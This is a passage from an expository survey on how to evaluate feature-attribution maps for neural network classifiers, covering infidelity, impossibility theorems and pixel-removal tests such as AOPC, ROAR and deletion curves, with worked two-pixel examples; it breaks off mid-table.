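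Since an exact forecast is usually impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method predicts the change in output. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of n features and correlated the sum of each set's scores with the actual drop in output when those features were removed. They repeated this for a thousand inputs per data set, with n from 1 to about 80% of the features. Occlusion was best for small sets, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on large sets. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same scores, which correlated almost perfectly with the drop in output at almost every n, because the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception v3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a pixel's effect wrong.

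So no method was best for every n, and a user who cares about single pixels should choose differently from one who cares about large regions. Correlation is a lenient measure, though, because it stays the same even if every score is ten times too large and each forecast is therefore wrong by a factor of ten.

### Infidelity and the best possible map

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced correlation with squared error, which does penalise a wrong scale. They also let the user choose which changes to the image matter. Let I be a random change, so that the image goes from x to x − I, and let w be a map with one score per unit of each pixel. Its infidelity is

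INFD(w) = E[(I · w − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where E is the average over the chosen changes. The first term is the forecast and the second is the actual drop.

Many familiar maps minimise this error for some choice of I:

| Changes to the image | Map with the least infidelity |
|---|---|
| All pixels go to the baseline together | Any complete map |
| One pixel changes by a tiny amount | Gradient |
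| One pixel goes to 0 | Occlusion |
| Random sets of pixels go to 0, with Shapley's weights | Shapley values |

The first, third and fourth rows hold after multiplying each score per unit by the pixel's change.

For a general choice of I, Yeh and colleagues give the minimiser as

w\* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I Iᵀ · G(I)],

where G(I) is the average gradient along the straight line from x − I to x, and the matrix E[I Iᵀ] must have an inverse. They describe this as a smoothed version of integrated gradients. But they also note that any other vector will do in place of G(I) as long as its product with I is the change in output. That product is all that the formula uses, so it simplifies to

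w\* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I · (f(x) − f(x − I))].

This is ordinary least-squares regression of the change in output on the change in input, without an intercept. It needs no gradients at all.

In the two-pixel network, suppose the three removals are equally likely. Then I is (3, 0), (0, 1) or (3, 1), and the formula gives two equations:

18w₁ + 3w₂ = 15 and 3w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.

Their solution is w\* = (8/9, −1/3). Multiplying by the pixel values gives scores of (8/3, −1/3). The next table compares these with other maps:

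| Map | Forecast without x₁ | Forecast without x₂ | Forecast without both | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual drop | 1 | −2 | 4 | |
| Integrated gradients (6, −2) | 6 | −2 | 4 | 8.33 |
| Occlusion (1, −2) | 1 | −2 | −1 | 8.33 |
| All zeros (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.00 |
| Positive-only LRP (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4.33 |
| Shapley values (3.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.17 |
| Best fit (8/3, −1/3) | 2.67 | −0.33 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

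The best fit spreads the interaction of 5 evenly, so each of the three forecasts is off by 5/3. Its scores sum to 7/3 instead of 4, so the map with the lowest average error is not complete. Shapley values have the smallest error of any complete map here, and dropping the completeness requirement reduces that error by a third.

More surprisingly, integrated gradients do worse than a map of zeros, which predicts that the output never changes. This is because they predict a drop of 6 when x₁ is removed, but the real drop is 1. Removing x₁ turns on the third hidden unit, which stays off along the straight line from black to the input. An infidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of some trivial map for comparison, although the zero map's better score doesn't make it a better explanation.

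For images, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove square patches, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. They measured infidelity on the image datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Map | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
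| Guided backpropagation times input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Shapley values (estimated) | 1.20 | 5.78 | not computed |
| Best fit for square patches | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

The last row has the lowest value by construction, since its method minimises the quantity in the table. The ImageNet result for guided backpropagation is more worrying, because that method had lower infidelity than integrated gradients even though its pattern hardly depends on the class. Low infidelity for one family of changes is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects what the class score depends on.

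For a small human study, Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One network relied only on the picture, the other only on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed which half the network used. They were right 88% of the time with the map of least infidelity, 53% with integrated gradients and 47% with the gradient, while random guessing would give 50%. The comparison favours the least-infidelity map because the researchers computed it for changes that remove the left or right half of the image, the same two halves the participants had to choose between. The study is good evidence that matching the changes to the question helps, but it doesn't show much about how well the method works when nobody knows the right regions in advance.

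### Every map is a fit to some neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a broader account in the same spirit, called local function approximation. An explanation is a simple model g, usually linear, that imitates the network f near an input x₀:

g\* = the g in G that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)].

Here G is the set of allowed simple models, ξ is a random change that defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g. Infidelity compares changes in output, while another mismatch compares gradients. For example, the single vector that matches the network's gradients along the line from baseline to image with the least squared error is the average of those gradients, which integrated gradients uses. Han and colleagues fit eight methods into this scheme, including occlusion, the gradient, integrated gradients and an estimator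 of Shapley values. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and the mismatch.

They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error, over all inputs, of the best single model in G. For any explanation g\* that fits well in its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d.

Since g\* is one member of G, its worst error over all inputs can't be smaller than d. The new neighbourhood can be the line from x₀ to an input where g\* has that error. This proof holds for any network.

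If only the three removals count as inputs, d is 5/3 in the two-pixel network. For any map, the error for removing x₁ alone plus the error for removing x₂ alone, minus the error for removing both, equals 5, so at least one of the three errors is 5/3 or more in absolute value. The occlusion map predicts single removals exactly but is wrong by 5 for the joint one.

The theorem is correct but implies little about any particular network, because d may be tiny and the bad neighbourhood may contain only images that nobody would ever use. Its more useful, practical lesson is that a user should choose the neighbourhood before the method, and that the neighbourhood should contain the changes for which the explanation has to hold. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that every attribution method has assumptions and that authors should report these along with the map.

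### Criteria that rank maps differently

Because the user chooses the changes, infidelity also doesn't settle which map is better. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares infidelity with two criteria that DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text. Both of these criteria start from a selected set of features, often the highest-scoring ones. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when those features are deleted, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those features are kept, and lower is better.

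Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In the two-pixel network, for example, the top pixel of the map (6, −2) is x₁, which gives a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of −2. The top pixel of the map (1, 2) is x₂, which gives a comprehensiveness of −2 and a sufficiency of 1. The first map is better on both criteria, but its infidelity over the three removals is 8.33, which is worse than the second map's 5.67.

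Neither result is a mistake, because infidelity depends on the size of every score, while the other two criteria depend only on which pixel comes first. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness, the accurate representation of a model's behaviour on a given input, is not fully specified until someone decides which comparisons count, how to judge each one and how to combine the judgements. The reasons for these choices need to come from the setting in which the explanation is used. When a US lender denies credit, for example, the law requires a notice listing the principal reasons. That supports judging a short list of reasons instead of a full vector of scores, but it does not settle which reference applicant to compare with.

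This seems right, but freedom to choose a criterion also makes it easy to choose one that makes a preferred method look good. Fixing the criterion before computing any maps would limit that.

### Guarantees for a set of pixels

Some criteria avoid the problem of adding scores by selecting a set of pixels instead of scoring every pixel. They guarantee that the output, or at least the decision, stays roughly the same while the other pixels vary.

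Macdonald and colleagues proposed rate-distortion explanations in 2019. The method keeps the selected pixels at their values in the image, fills the rest with random values, and defines distortion as the average squared change in output. The explanation is the smallest set of pixels whose distortion stays within a tolerance the user chooses. The name comes from data compression, where the goal is to find the shortest code that reproduces a signal closely enough.

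In the two-pixel network at (3, 1), let a free pixel take any value from 0 to 3 with equal probability. Keeping x₁ gives a distortion of 1, and keeping x₂ gives 2.83. With a tolerance of 1, the explanation is x₁ alone, but with a tolerance of 0.5 it must include both pixels. The result depends on how the free pixels are filled in, so one must choose a distribution instead of a baseline. Finding the smallest set is computationally intractable in general, so practical versions approximate it.

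A stricter guarantee requires the decision to hold for every possible filling of the inputs that aren't fixed. Suppose the classifier accepts an input when its output is at least 3. With x₁ fixed at 3, the lowest output for x₂ between 0 and 3 is 3, at x₂ = 1.5, so the decision always holds. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output is at least 3 for only about 17% of the values of x₁.

Checking every filling is impossible for a large network unless something limits how fast its output can change. Xue, Alur and Wong supplied such a limit in 2023. They call a selection stable if revealing further parts of the image doesn't change the predicted class. To certify this, they replace the classifier with an average of its class probabilities over many random maskings, each of which keeps a given patch with probability λ. Revealing one patch affects only the maskings that keep it, so it changes the averaged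 probability by at most λ.

For example, suppose λ is 1/8 and the top two classes have averaged probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. Revealing one patch can lower the first by 1/8 and raise the second by 1/8, which narrows the gap of 0.7 by at most 0.25. Revealing any two further patches therefore cannot change the top class, but revealing three might. However, the classifier receives only one patch in eight at a time, which usually hurts accuracy, and the guarantee holds for the averaged classifier, not the original one.

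In 2025 Jin and colleagues relaxed the guarantee to a probability. They draw random additions of up to r patches to estimate a selection's stability, the share of additions that leave the prediction unchanged. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for random samples, about 740 additions are enough to estimate the stability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This works for any classifier and image size. But a selection with 99% stability may still have a few additions that flip the prediction, which an adversary would look for.

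These guarantees show that the selected pixels are enough for the decision, which is often what a user wants to know. They don't measure how much each pixel contributes or predict what would happen if a selected pixel changed.

### Why a complete map can be no better than guessing

Interaction is not the only obstacle to a forecast. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, found another that arises even with a single input. Consider three small networks with the input x = 3 and the baseline 0:

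| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Score of x | Output at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 3x − 3·ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Since there is only one input, every complete method must give it a score of 6. But raising x from 3 to 4 raises the output of the first network, leaves the output of the second unchanged and lowers the output of the third. Because the score is the same for all three networks, it can't be used to predict which of these changes will happen.

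Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. A user applies a rule, possibly randomized, to the map to decide between two claims about the network near the image, such as "raising this pixel raises the output" and "raising this pixel lowers it". As in medical testing, the rule's sensitivity is its probability of a correct answer when the first claim is true, and its specificity is the same probability for the second claim. Both are worst-case values over all models for which the claim holds. A rule that ignores the map and picks the first claim with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1.

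The theorem is that for any complete and linear method, no rule does better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

The core of the proof is that the first and third networks in the table both give a score of 6. Any rule that receives only this score must pick "raises" with the same probability p for both networks, so it is right with probability p for the first and 1 − p for the third.

Linearity extends the argument to many pixels. If the output is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel must get the score that its own function would get alone. By completeness, that score is the function's value at the image minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average if the baseline is a distribution. Changing the shape of each function near the image therefore leaves the map unchanged, as long as these values stay the same. This form of linearity follows from the usual linearity axiom and the dummy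 axiom, and both integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy it.

The proof also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with either behaviour near the image and a compensating bend elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, and the examples in the table need only one ReLU. The baseline must also reach beyond the neighbourhood the user asks about, or there would be no room for the compensating bend.

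The theorem covers tasks for which people use these maps, such as recourse, where a rejected applicant asks which entry to change, and the search for spurious features, where a developer wants to know whether the output depends on a watermark at all. In the second network of the table, small changes to x have no effect on the output, but x's score is as high as in the first network.

### Replies to the theorem

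Integrated gradients can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to predict local changes. Its scores account for the change from the baseline to the image, and in the table they are correct for all three networks. Sundararajan and colleagues criticize the gradient for giving an input no credit where the function is flat, whereas under the theorem the same indifference to local slope is a fault of complete methods. The defense is fair, but it doesn't help the applicant or the developer, who ask about changes near the input.

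The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its values in the table, 2, 0 and −2, are all correct. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed like this if the neighbourhood is small enough. Further away, it fails too. In the third network, lowering x from 3 to 1 lowers the output from 6 to 4, but extrapolating from the gradient gives a rise to 10.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, and attribution maps may be more reliable on trained networks than on networks constructed to make them fail. In response, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the sign of the attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time, so failure is not limited to a few unusual functions. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, where complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing. The experiments matter more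 for practice, because the theorem could hold even if maps worked well on nearly every network people train.

Stronger assumptions about the model can restore some information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that the output and gradient at one point are uninformative if the model could be any polynomial. For any list of other inputs and any labels for them, some polynomial has the given output and gradient at the first point and fits all the labels. The explanation is informative if the gradient is bounded and can't change faster than some known rate β. A step of length λ in a direction with slope s then raises the output by at least

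λs − βλ²/2.

With a slope of 2 and β = 4, a step of 0.5 raises the output by at least 0.5. A ReLU network has no such β because its gradient jumps. For other networks, the known bounds on β may be too large to be useful.

Recourse has another problem that no method removes. Suppose a classifier accepts inputs of −1 or less and inputs of 1 or more, and a user can change x by at most 1. From just below 0 only a decrease leads to acceptance, and from just above 0 only an increase does. A score that gives the right direction must therefore be negative just below 0 and positive just above it. If the score varies continuously, it is zero at x = 0 and gives no direction there, even though a change of 1 either way would lead to acceptance. A map therefore has to jump at some inputs or fail to give a direction.

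Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To learn whether raising a pixel tends to raise the output, one can draw many inputs near the image, raise the pixel in each and count how often the output rises. The researchers prove that such a procedure achieves high sensitivity and specificity, with about 20,000 evaluations in their example. Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar figure of about 18,400 samples for estimating a share to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence.

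That is far more computation than integrated gradients usually take, and each new question needs its own samples. Random sampling can clearly answer a question about the average effect in a neighbourhood, but it can easily miss a rare input that reverses the decision. Still, there is a strong case for querying the model directly when someone has access to it and a definite question. Maps are more useful when the user doesn't yet know what to ask, because one map can help them choose which of 50,000 pixels to test.

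### Rankings of correlated features

A more recent impossibility result concerns feature rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when input features are strongly correlated (collinearity), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is stable if it stays the same when the model is retrained with another random seed, and complete if it ranks every pair of features without ties. If two features carry nearly the same information, one trained model may rely more on the first and an equally good one on the second, so any fixed ranking of the two must contradict one of the models.

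They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, and suggest averaging importance over many retrained models and accepting ties. That may be good advice for finding out which features matter in the data. But the result is about a feature's importance over a whole data set and across several models, so it doesn't limit how accurately a map can describe one trained network's output for one image.

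The paper also misstates the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which limits what anyone can infer from the scores of complete and linear methods about the network's behaviour near the input. The paper says they proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but integrated gradients and Shapley values satisfy both. Sarpong and Commey make a similar mistake when they summarise the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

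## Experiments that remove pixels

Anyone who can run a network can test an attribution map by removing pixels. The experimenter replaces pixels in order, from highest score to lowest, and records the network's output after each step. If the network relies on the pixels with the highest scores, the output should fall quickly.

### Region perturbation

Samek and colleagues based their test on one from the original LRP paper, where Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels of black-and-white images one at a time. The newer version also works on colour images and on regions of any size. It divides the image into regions and sorts them from the highest score to the lowest. Starting from the image x⁽⁰⁾ = x, it replaces the content of the top region to get x⁽¹⁾, then the next region as well to get x⁽²⁾, and so on for L steps. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop in output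 along the way:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)] ⟩.

The sum runs from k = 0 to L, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test images. A higher AOPC means the output fell sooner or further.

In the two-pixel network at (3, 1), let each pixel be a region, and let removal set a pixel to 0. If x₁ is removed first, the output falls from 4 to 3 and then to 0. The drops from the original output are 0, 1 and 4, so the AOPC is 5/3. If x₂ is removed first, the output rises to 6 before it falls to 0, and the AOPC is (0 − 2 + 4)/3 = 2/3. The average AOPC for a random order is 7/6.

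| Map | Scores (x₁, x₂) | Removed first | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (6, −2) | x₁ | 5/3 |
| Shapley values | (3.5, 0.5) | x₁ | 5/3 |
| Positive-only LRP | (4, 0) | x₁ | 5/3 |
| Copy of the image | (3, 1) | x₁ | 5/3 |
| Saliency map | (2, 2) | either | 7/6 |
| Deconvolution | (0, 3) | x₂ | 2/3 |

The test rightly penalises deconvolution for giving a high score to x₂, a pixel whose removal raises the output. The saliency map does no better than chance because its absolute values give both pixels the same score.

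But AOPC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their size or sign. x₂ is evidence against the class under integrated gradients and evidence for it under Shapley values, yet both maps have an AOPC of 5/3. Multiplying every pixel's score by ten or adding 100 to it doesn't change the AOPC, so the test can't detect whether the scores sum to the output. Even a copy of the image gets the maximum score here, although it contains no information about the network. In a photograph with hundreds of regions, ranking them by brightness would rarely do so well.

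### LRP, deconvolution and saliency maps compared

Samek and colleagues used two convolutional networks of the same design, both trained by other researchers. One was trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene using about 2.4 million photographs from MIT Places, and the other was trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Samek's team tested the scene network on 5,040 images from MIT Places and 5,040 from SUN397, another collection of scenes, and the ImageNet network on 5,040 images from ILSVRC2012. Each map explained the class the network predicted, so the experiment needed no labels.

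Each region was a square of 9 by 9 pixels, or 0.157% of the image. The team filled each region with uniformly random values and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. After 100 steps, the most they could run, 15.7% of the image had been replaced. Smaller regions would have covered less of the image in the same number of steps, and 9 by 9 pixels is roughly the size of the networks' filters. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

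LRP had the highest AOPC on all three data sets, deconvolution came second, and saliency maps came last. With the same network, saliency maps did worse than a random order on SUN397 but clearly better than random on MIT Places, at least in the early steps. Samek and colleagues suggest that SUN397 images differ from the photographs the network was trained on, so the derivatives there describe a part of the function that training never shaped properly. They expect this to affect LRP and deconvolution less because those maps don't describe purely local changes. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two data sets may differ in other ways.

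The team had invented LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't favour it, because region perturbation assumes only that a good map ranks regions by relevance, which is unrelated to conservation. If anything, they think the set-up was slightly unfair to LRP, which treats an output of zero as neutral. These networks had learned only to give the correct class the highest score, so their point of greatest uncertainty is probably at some positive value. The team didn't retrain them because they wanted to use other people's classifiers unmodified.

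The main argument is correct, since rescaling a map leaves its AOPC unchanged. For the same reason, LRP's better score is not evidence for conservation. The comparison between LRP rules supports this reading, as the epsilon rule, which gives up exact conservation, did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 (β = −1 in the paper, which writes the rule with a plus sign). The team ran the epsilon rule with ε = 0.01 and ε = 100, and at the smaller value it should be close to gradient times input. LRP may therefore outperform saliency maps largely because it keeps the signs and multiplies by the pixel values.

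AOPC also depends on the network and the images. On CIFAR-10, AOPC and accuracy rose together as a network trained, and Samek and colleagues hope to use AOPC to judge networks without labelled data. They also found that the methods beat a random order by much less on the two scene collections than on ILSVRC2012, because a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere. An AOPC value is therefore useful only for comparing maps of the same network on the same images.

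The 2015 preprint also reports how well the maps compress, as a separate measure of quality. On ILSVRC2012, the average PNG file was 154 kB for LRP, 164 kB for deconvolution and 177 kB for saliency maps. The team takes a small file as a sign that the map contains little noise. This is reasonable, but file size alone is not enough to judge a map's quality, because a blank map would compress best.

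### Deletion and insertion curves

Many later papers use a pair of curves that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2018. For an image of N pixels,

deletion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(image with the top k pixels replaced),

insertion = (1/N) · Σₖ f(blank image with the top k pixels restored),

where k runs from 1 to N. The blank image may be black, grey or a blurred copy of the original, and f is usually the probability of the class. A good map has low deletion and high insertion. In the two-pixel network, ranking x₁ first gives a deletion of 1.5 and an insertion of 5, while ranking x₂ first gives 3 and 3.5.

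If AOPC removes every pixel and uses the same replacement as deletion, the two scores contain the same information, because AOPC equals N/(N + 1) times f(x) minus the deletion score. Insertion measures whether the top pixels are enough to produce a high output without the others. Deletion and insertion can favour different maps when pixels are redundant. For example, no single ranking is best on both for f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.6x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a black reference. Removing x₁ alone has no effect because x₂ keeps the maximum at 1, so the best order for deletion starts with x₃. Starting from black, adding x₁ or x₂ raises the output by 1 and adding x₃ raises it by only 0.6, so the best order for insertion starts with x₁ or x₂.

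Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, trained a network to produce maps that do well on these two curves. Sorting pixels has no useful derivative, so they replaced the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. They then compared their method with others on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a vision transformer as the classifier and averaging over black, grey and blurred references:

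| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |
| Metric-Driven Attributions | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| Trained network | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| Trained network, refined on each image | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% |

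TIS removes sets of image patches and measures the effect. For each image, Metric-Driven Attributions searches for the map with the best curves. The last column comes from another test, which scales the map to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and records how much of the output is lost. Unlike the curves, this test depends on the values of the scores as well as their order.

As expected, methods designed to optimise the curves do well on them. Metric-Driven Attributions beats integrated gradients on both curves but loses twice as much of the output in the last column, so a good pixel order doesn't guarantee useful values. The average drop also has a weakness, since a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image untouched and loses none of the output.

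Using deletion to compare pixel-level maps has a more serious problem. A map may get a low deletion score because its removed pixels form a pattern that confuses the classifier, even if the classifier hardly used those pixels in the original image. Schinagl and colleagues worried that a map trained pixel by pixel could similarly exploit fine-grained artefacts that target weaknesses of the particular classifier, so they ranked the cells of a coarse grid and kept changing its size and position during training. They also call the curves proxy measures and list the curves' sensitivity to the reference image among the known shortcomings.

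### Images unlike the training data

An image with blanked-out squares is off-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images used to train the network. The output may therefore drop only because the squares are unfamiliar, not because the removed pixels were important.

In the two-pixel network, removing x₁ gives the input (0, 1), where the unit ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) turns on and adds 4 to the output. If no training image had a black left pixel beside a bright right one, training did not constrain the unit's effect on such inputs. A network without the unit has the same output and gradient at (3, 1), the image being explained, but its output at (0, 1) is −1 instead of 3. This difference raises the AOPC for removing x₁ first from 5/3 to 3.

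Samek and colleagues knew that their perturbed images were off-distribution and considered this an advantage. They wanted to call a region relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. Generating realistic replacements would require a second model, whose assumptions could bias the result. Uniform noise avoids this bias and treats all regions alike.

This is a coherent definition of relevance, but the AOPC still depends on how removed pixels are replaced. If removed pixels in the two-pixel network take random values between 0 and 3 instead of 0, the average AOPC falls from 1.67 to 0.61 when x₁ is removed first, and from 0.67 to −0.08 when x₂ is removed first. Removing x₁ first still gives the higher AOPC here, but the order is not guaranteed to stay the same in other networks.

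Artefacts from replacing pixels may affect some maps more than others, even when the test uses the same replacement for all of them. The removed pixels form scattered specks if the map is noisy and large patches if it is smooth, and a network may react quite differently to the two.

### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training networks on the blanked images so that such images would be familiar to them. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), computes a map for every image in the data set and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with a constant. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means the maps were better at finding informative pixels. They trained five networks for each method and each share of removed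 pixels to control for random variation.

The procedure behaved correctly on artificial data, where the informative inputs were known. When the uninformative inputs were removed first, accuracy stayed the same until 75% of the inputs were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. On photographs, several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ordering of the pixels.

Smaller studies found similar results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested networks retrained on CIFAR-10. When pixels were selected for removal with integrated gradients, DeepSHAP or guided backpropagation, the networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone. Accuracy did drop with Grad-CAM and several other methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports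 that integrated gradients performed poorly, and describes this as noteworthy because the method satisfies completeness and sensitivity.

But completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, not their order, so it doesn't ensure that the most informative pixels come first.

### What retraining measures

Retraining also changes what the experiment tests. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that AOPC measures one particular network, whereas ROAR measures a series of newly trained ones and so is more informative about which features matter in the data set.

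For example, suppose two pixels each reveal the class on their own, and a network uses only the left one. A correct map gives all the credit to the left pixel. When ROAR removes that pixel and retrains, the new network learns to use the one on the right, so accuracy doesn't fall. The map gets the worst possible result even though it was correct about the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all of the completely redundant inputs are removed. A drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a map found informative pixels, but the lack of a drop is poor evidence that it misdescribed the network.

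Srinivas and Fleuret, who used ROAR to test their FullGrad maps on CIFAR-100, note that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a map traces the outline of every boat exactly, removing its top-ranked pixels leaves a boat-shaped hole that the new network can use to recognise boats. Accuracy then stays high, so the precise map scores poorly.

Smooth maps also have an advantage. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can often guess a scattered missing pixel from those around it, but it can't guess a large missing patch this way. In the 2021 CIFAR-10 study, the researchers suspected that Grad-CAM slightly outperformed their own method because its maps were smoother. When they smoothed their own maps, the lead disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind and examines it using the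 data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing a signal can't add information about its source. Blurring a map without using the network therefore can't make it more informative about the network, so a test that rewards blurring must be measuring something else. The same bias may explain the poor results of integrated gradients, whose maps tend to be noisy.

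Finally, ROAR takes a lot of computation. The 2019 pruning study compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, for a total of 120 networks. It had to leave out ImageNet for this reason.

### Repairs

Later tests are designed to keep the images similar to the training images without training a new network for every map. In 2022, Rong and colleagues proposed ROAD (remove and debias), which fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The filled region blends into its surroundings, so the image looks less strange and the outline of the removed area is harder to see. Because ROAD keeps the original network, it takes far less computation than ROAR and tests the network that the user wants to explain.

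But blending can't remove the advantage of smooth maps, because averaging the neighbours estimates a single missing pixel well but the middle of a large missing patch poorly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports the bias towards blurry maps for both ROAD and ROAR.

F-Fidelity, proposed by Zheng and colleagues in 2024, fine-tunes the network once on images with randomly placed gaps and uses that fine-tuned network to test every map. Because the gaps are random, the network can't learn to infer the class from their shape. At test time, the method removes only a random part of the pixels that the map selects, which keeps the images similar to those used in fine-tuning. This seems a sensible compromise, though the test uses the fine-tuned network instead of the original one.

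Experiments that remove pixels either test the original network on images unlike those it was trained on, or change the network by training it on such images. For explaining a network already in use, it seems better to test the original with several kinds of replacement. If two maps rank in the same order under black, blurred and interpolated replacements, the ranking is much less likely to come from an odd reaction to blank squares.

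### Whether the tests agree

If removal tests all measured the same property, they should rank attribution methods in roughly the same order. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) examined this with reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. These tests check, for instance, whether the ranking of methods is similar from image to image and whether two measures of the same quality agree. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the paper found that the metrics do not measure the same notion of fidelity. They also quote a 2025 study of fidelity metrics, which concluded that some "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

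Nishankar and colleagues ran into a similar problem while testing HiLRP. They used faithfulness correlation, which is the correlation between summed attribution scores and actual drops in output over random sets of pixels. Ancona and colleagues used nearly the same measurement for sensitivity-n. Over 118 combinations of model and method, the average correlation ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085. The correlations for individual images varied much more, with a typical standard deviation of 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the metric can't separate good methods from bad ones on modern vision transformers.

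The comparison with 0.23 overstates the case, because an average over many images varies much less than a single score. If each average covers 100 images, as in the main benchmark, its standard error is about 0.023, and pure noise would spread 118 averages over roughly −0.06 to 0.06. The actual range is slightly wider, so some differences between methods may be real. The practical conclusion still holds, because those differences would be tiny and a correlation of 0.085 is close to useless for forecasting.

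The explanation is less certain. According to Nishankar and colleagues, these networks are so robust that masking an important region hardly changes the output. But they also compared maps with Shapley values for image segments, which are also computed by removing parts of the image. For Swin-T, one of the networks, the rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for HiLRP and 0.19 for integrated gradients. If removal never changed the output much, the Shapley values would be mostly noise, and no map could match them as well as HiLRP's did. The problem may therefore come from the random sets of pixels as much as from the networks' robustness.

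The low correlation could also mean that all the maps were bad at predicting changes in the output, rather than that the metric failed. Nishankar and colleagues reject this reading partly because maps that located objects accurately scored no better than maps that located them poorly, but a map can point to the right object without predicting what happens when pixels are removed. They then favoured conservation and agreement with Shapley values, two criteria on which their own method does well.

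### What each test takes a map to claim

Shanklin and colleagues offer a more general explanation for such disagreements. They sort eight existing criteria into three groups by what each one requires of a map:

- **Correspondence.** The scores should predict or track changes in the output. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation belong here.
- **Dependence.** Disturbing the top features should change the output. This group includes AOPC and comprehensiveness.
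- **Retained support.** The top features should be enough for a high output, or disturbing the others should make no difference. Insertion and sufficiency are examples.

ROAR doesn't fit this scheme because it compares different networks, whereas the other tests compare different inputs to one network.

The groups can disagree even without noise or odd-looking images. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a function of four features whose output is 20 when all are present. It never falls when a feature is added. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three maps, and use the two highest-scoring features for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The first three columns below are their results, and the last two follow from the same function:

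| Map | Infidelity (low) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | AOPC (high) | Insertion (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 | **13.2** | 10 |
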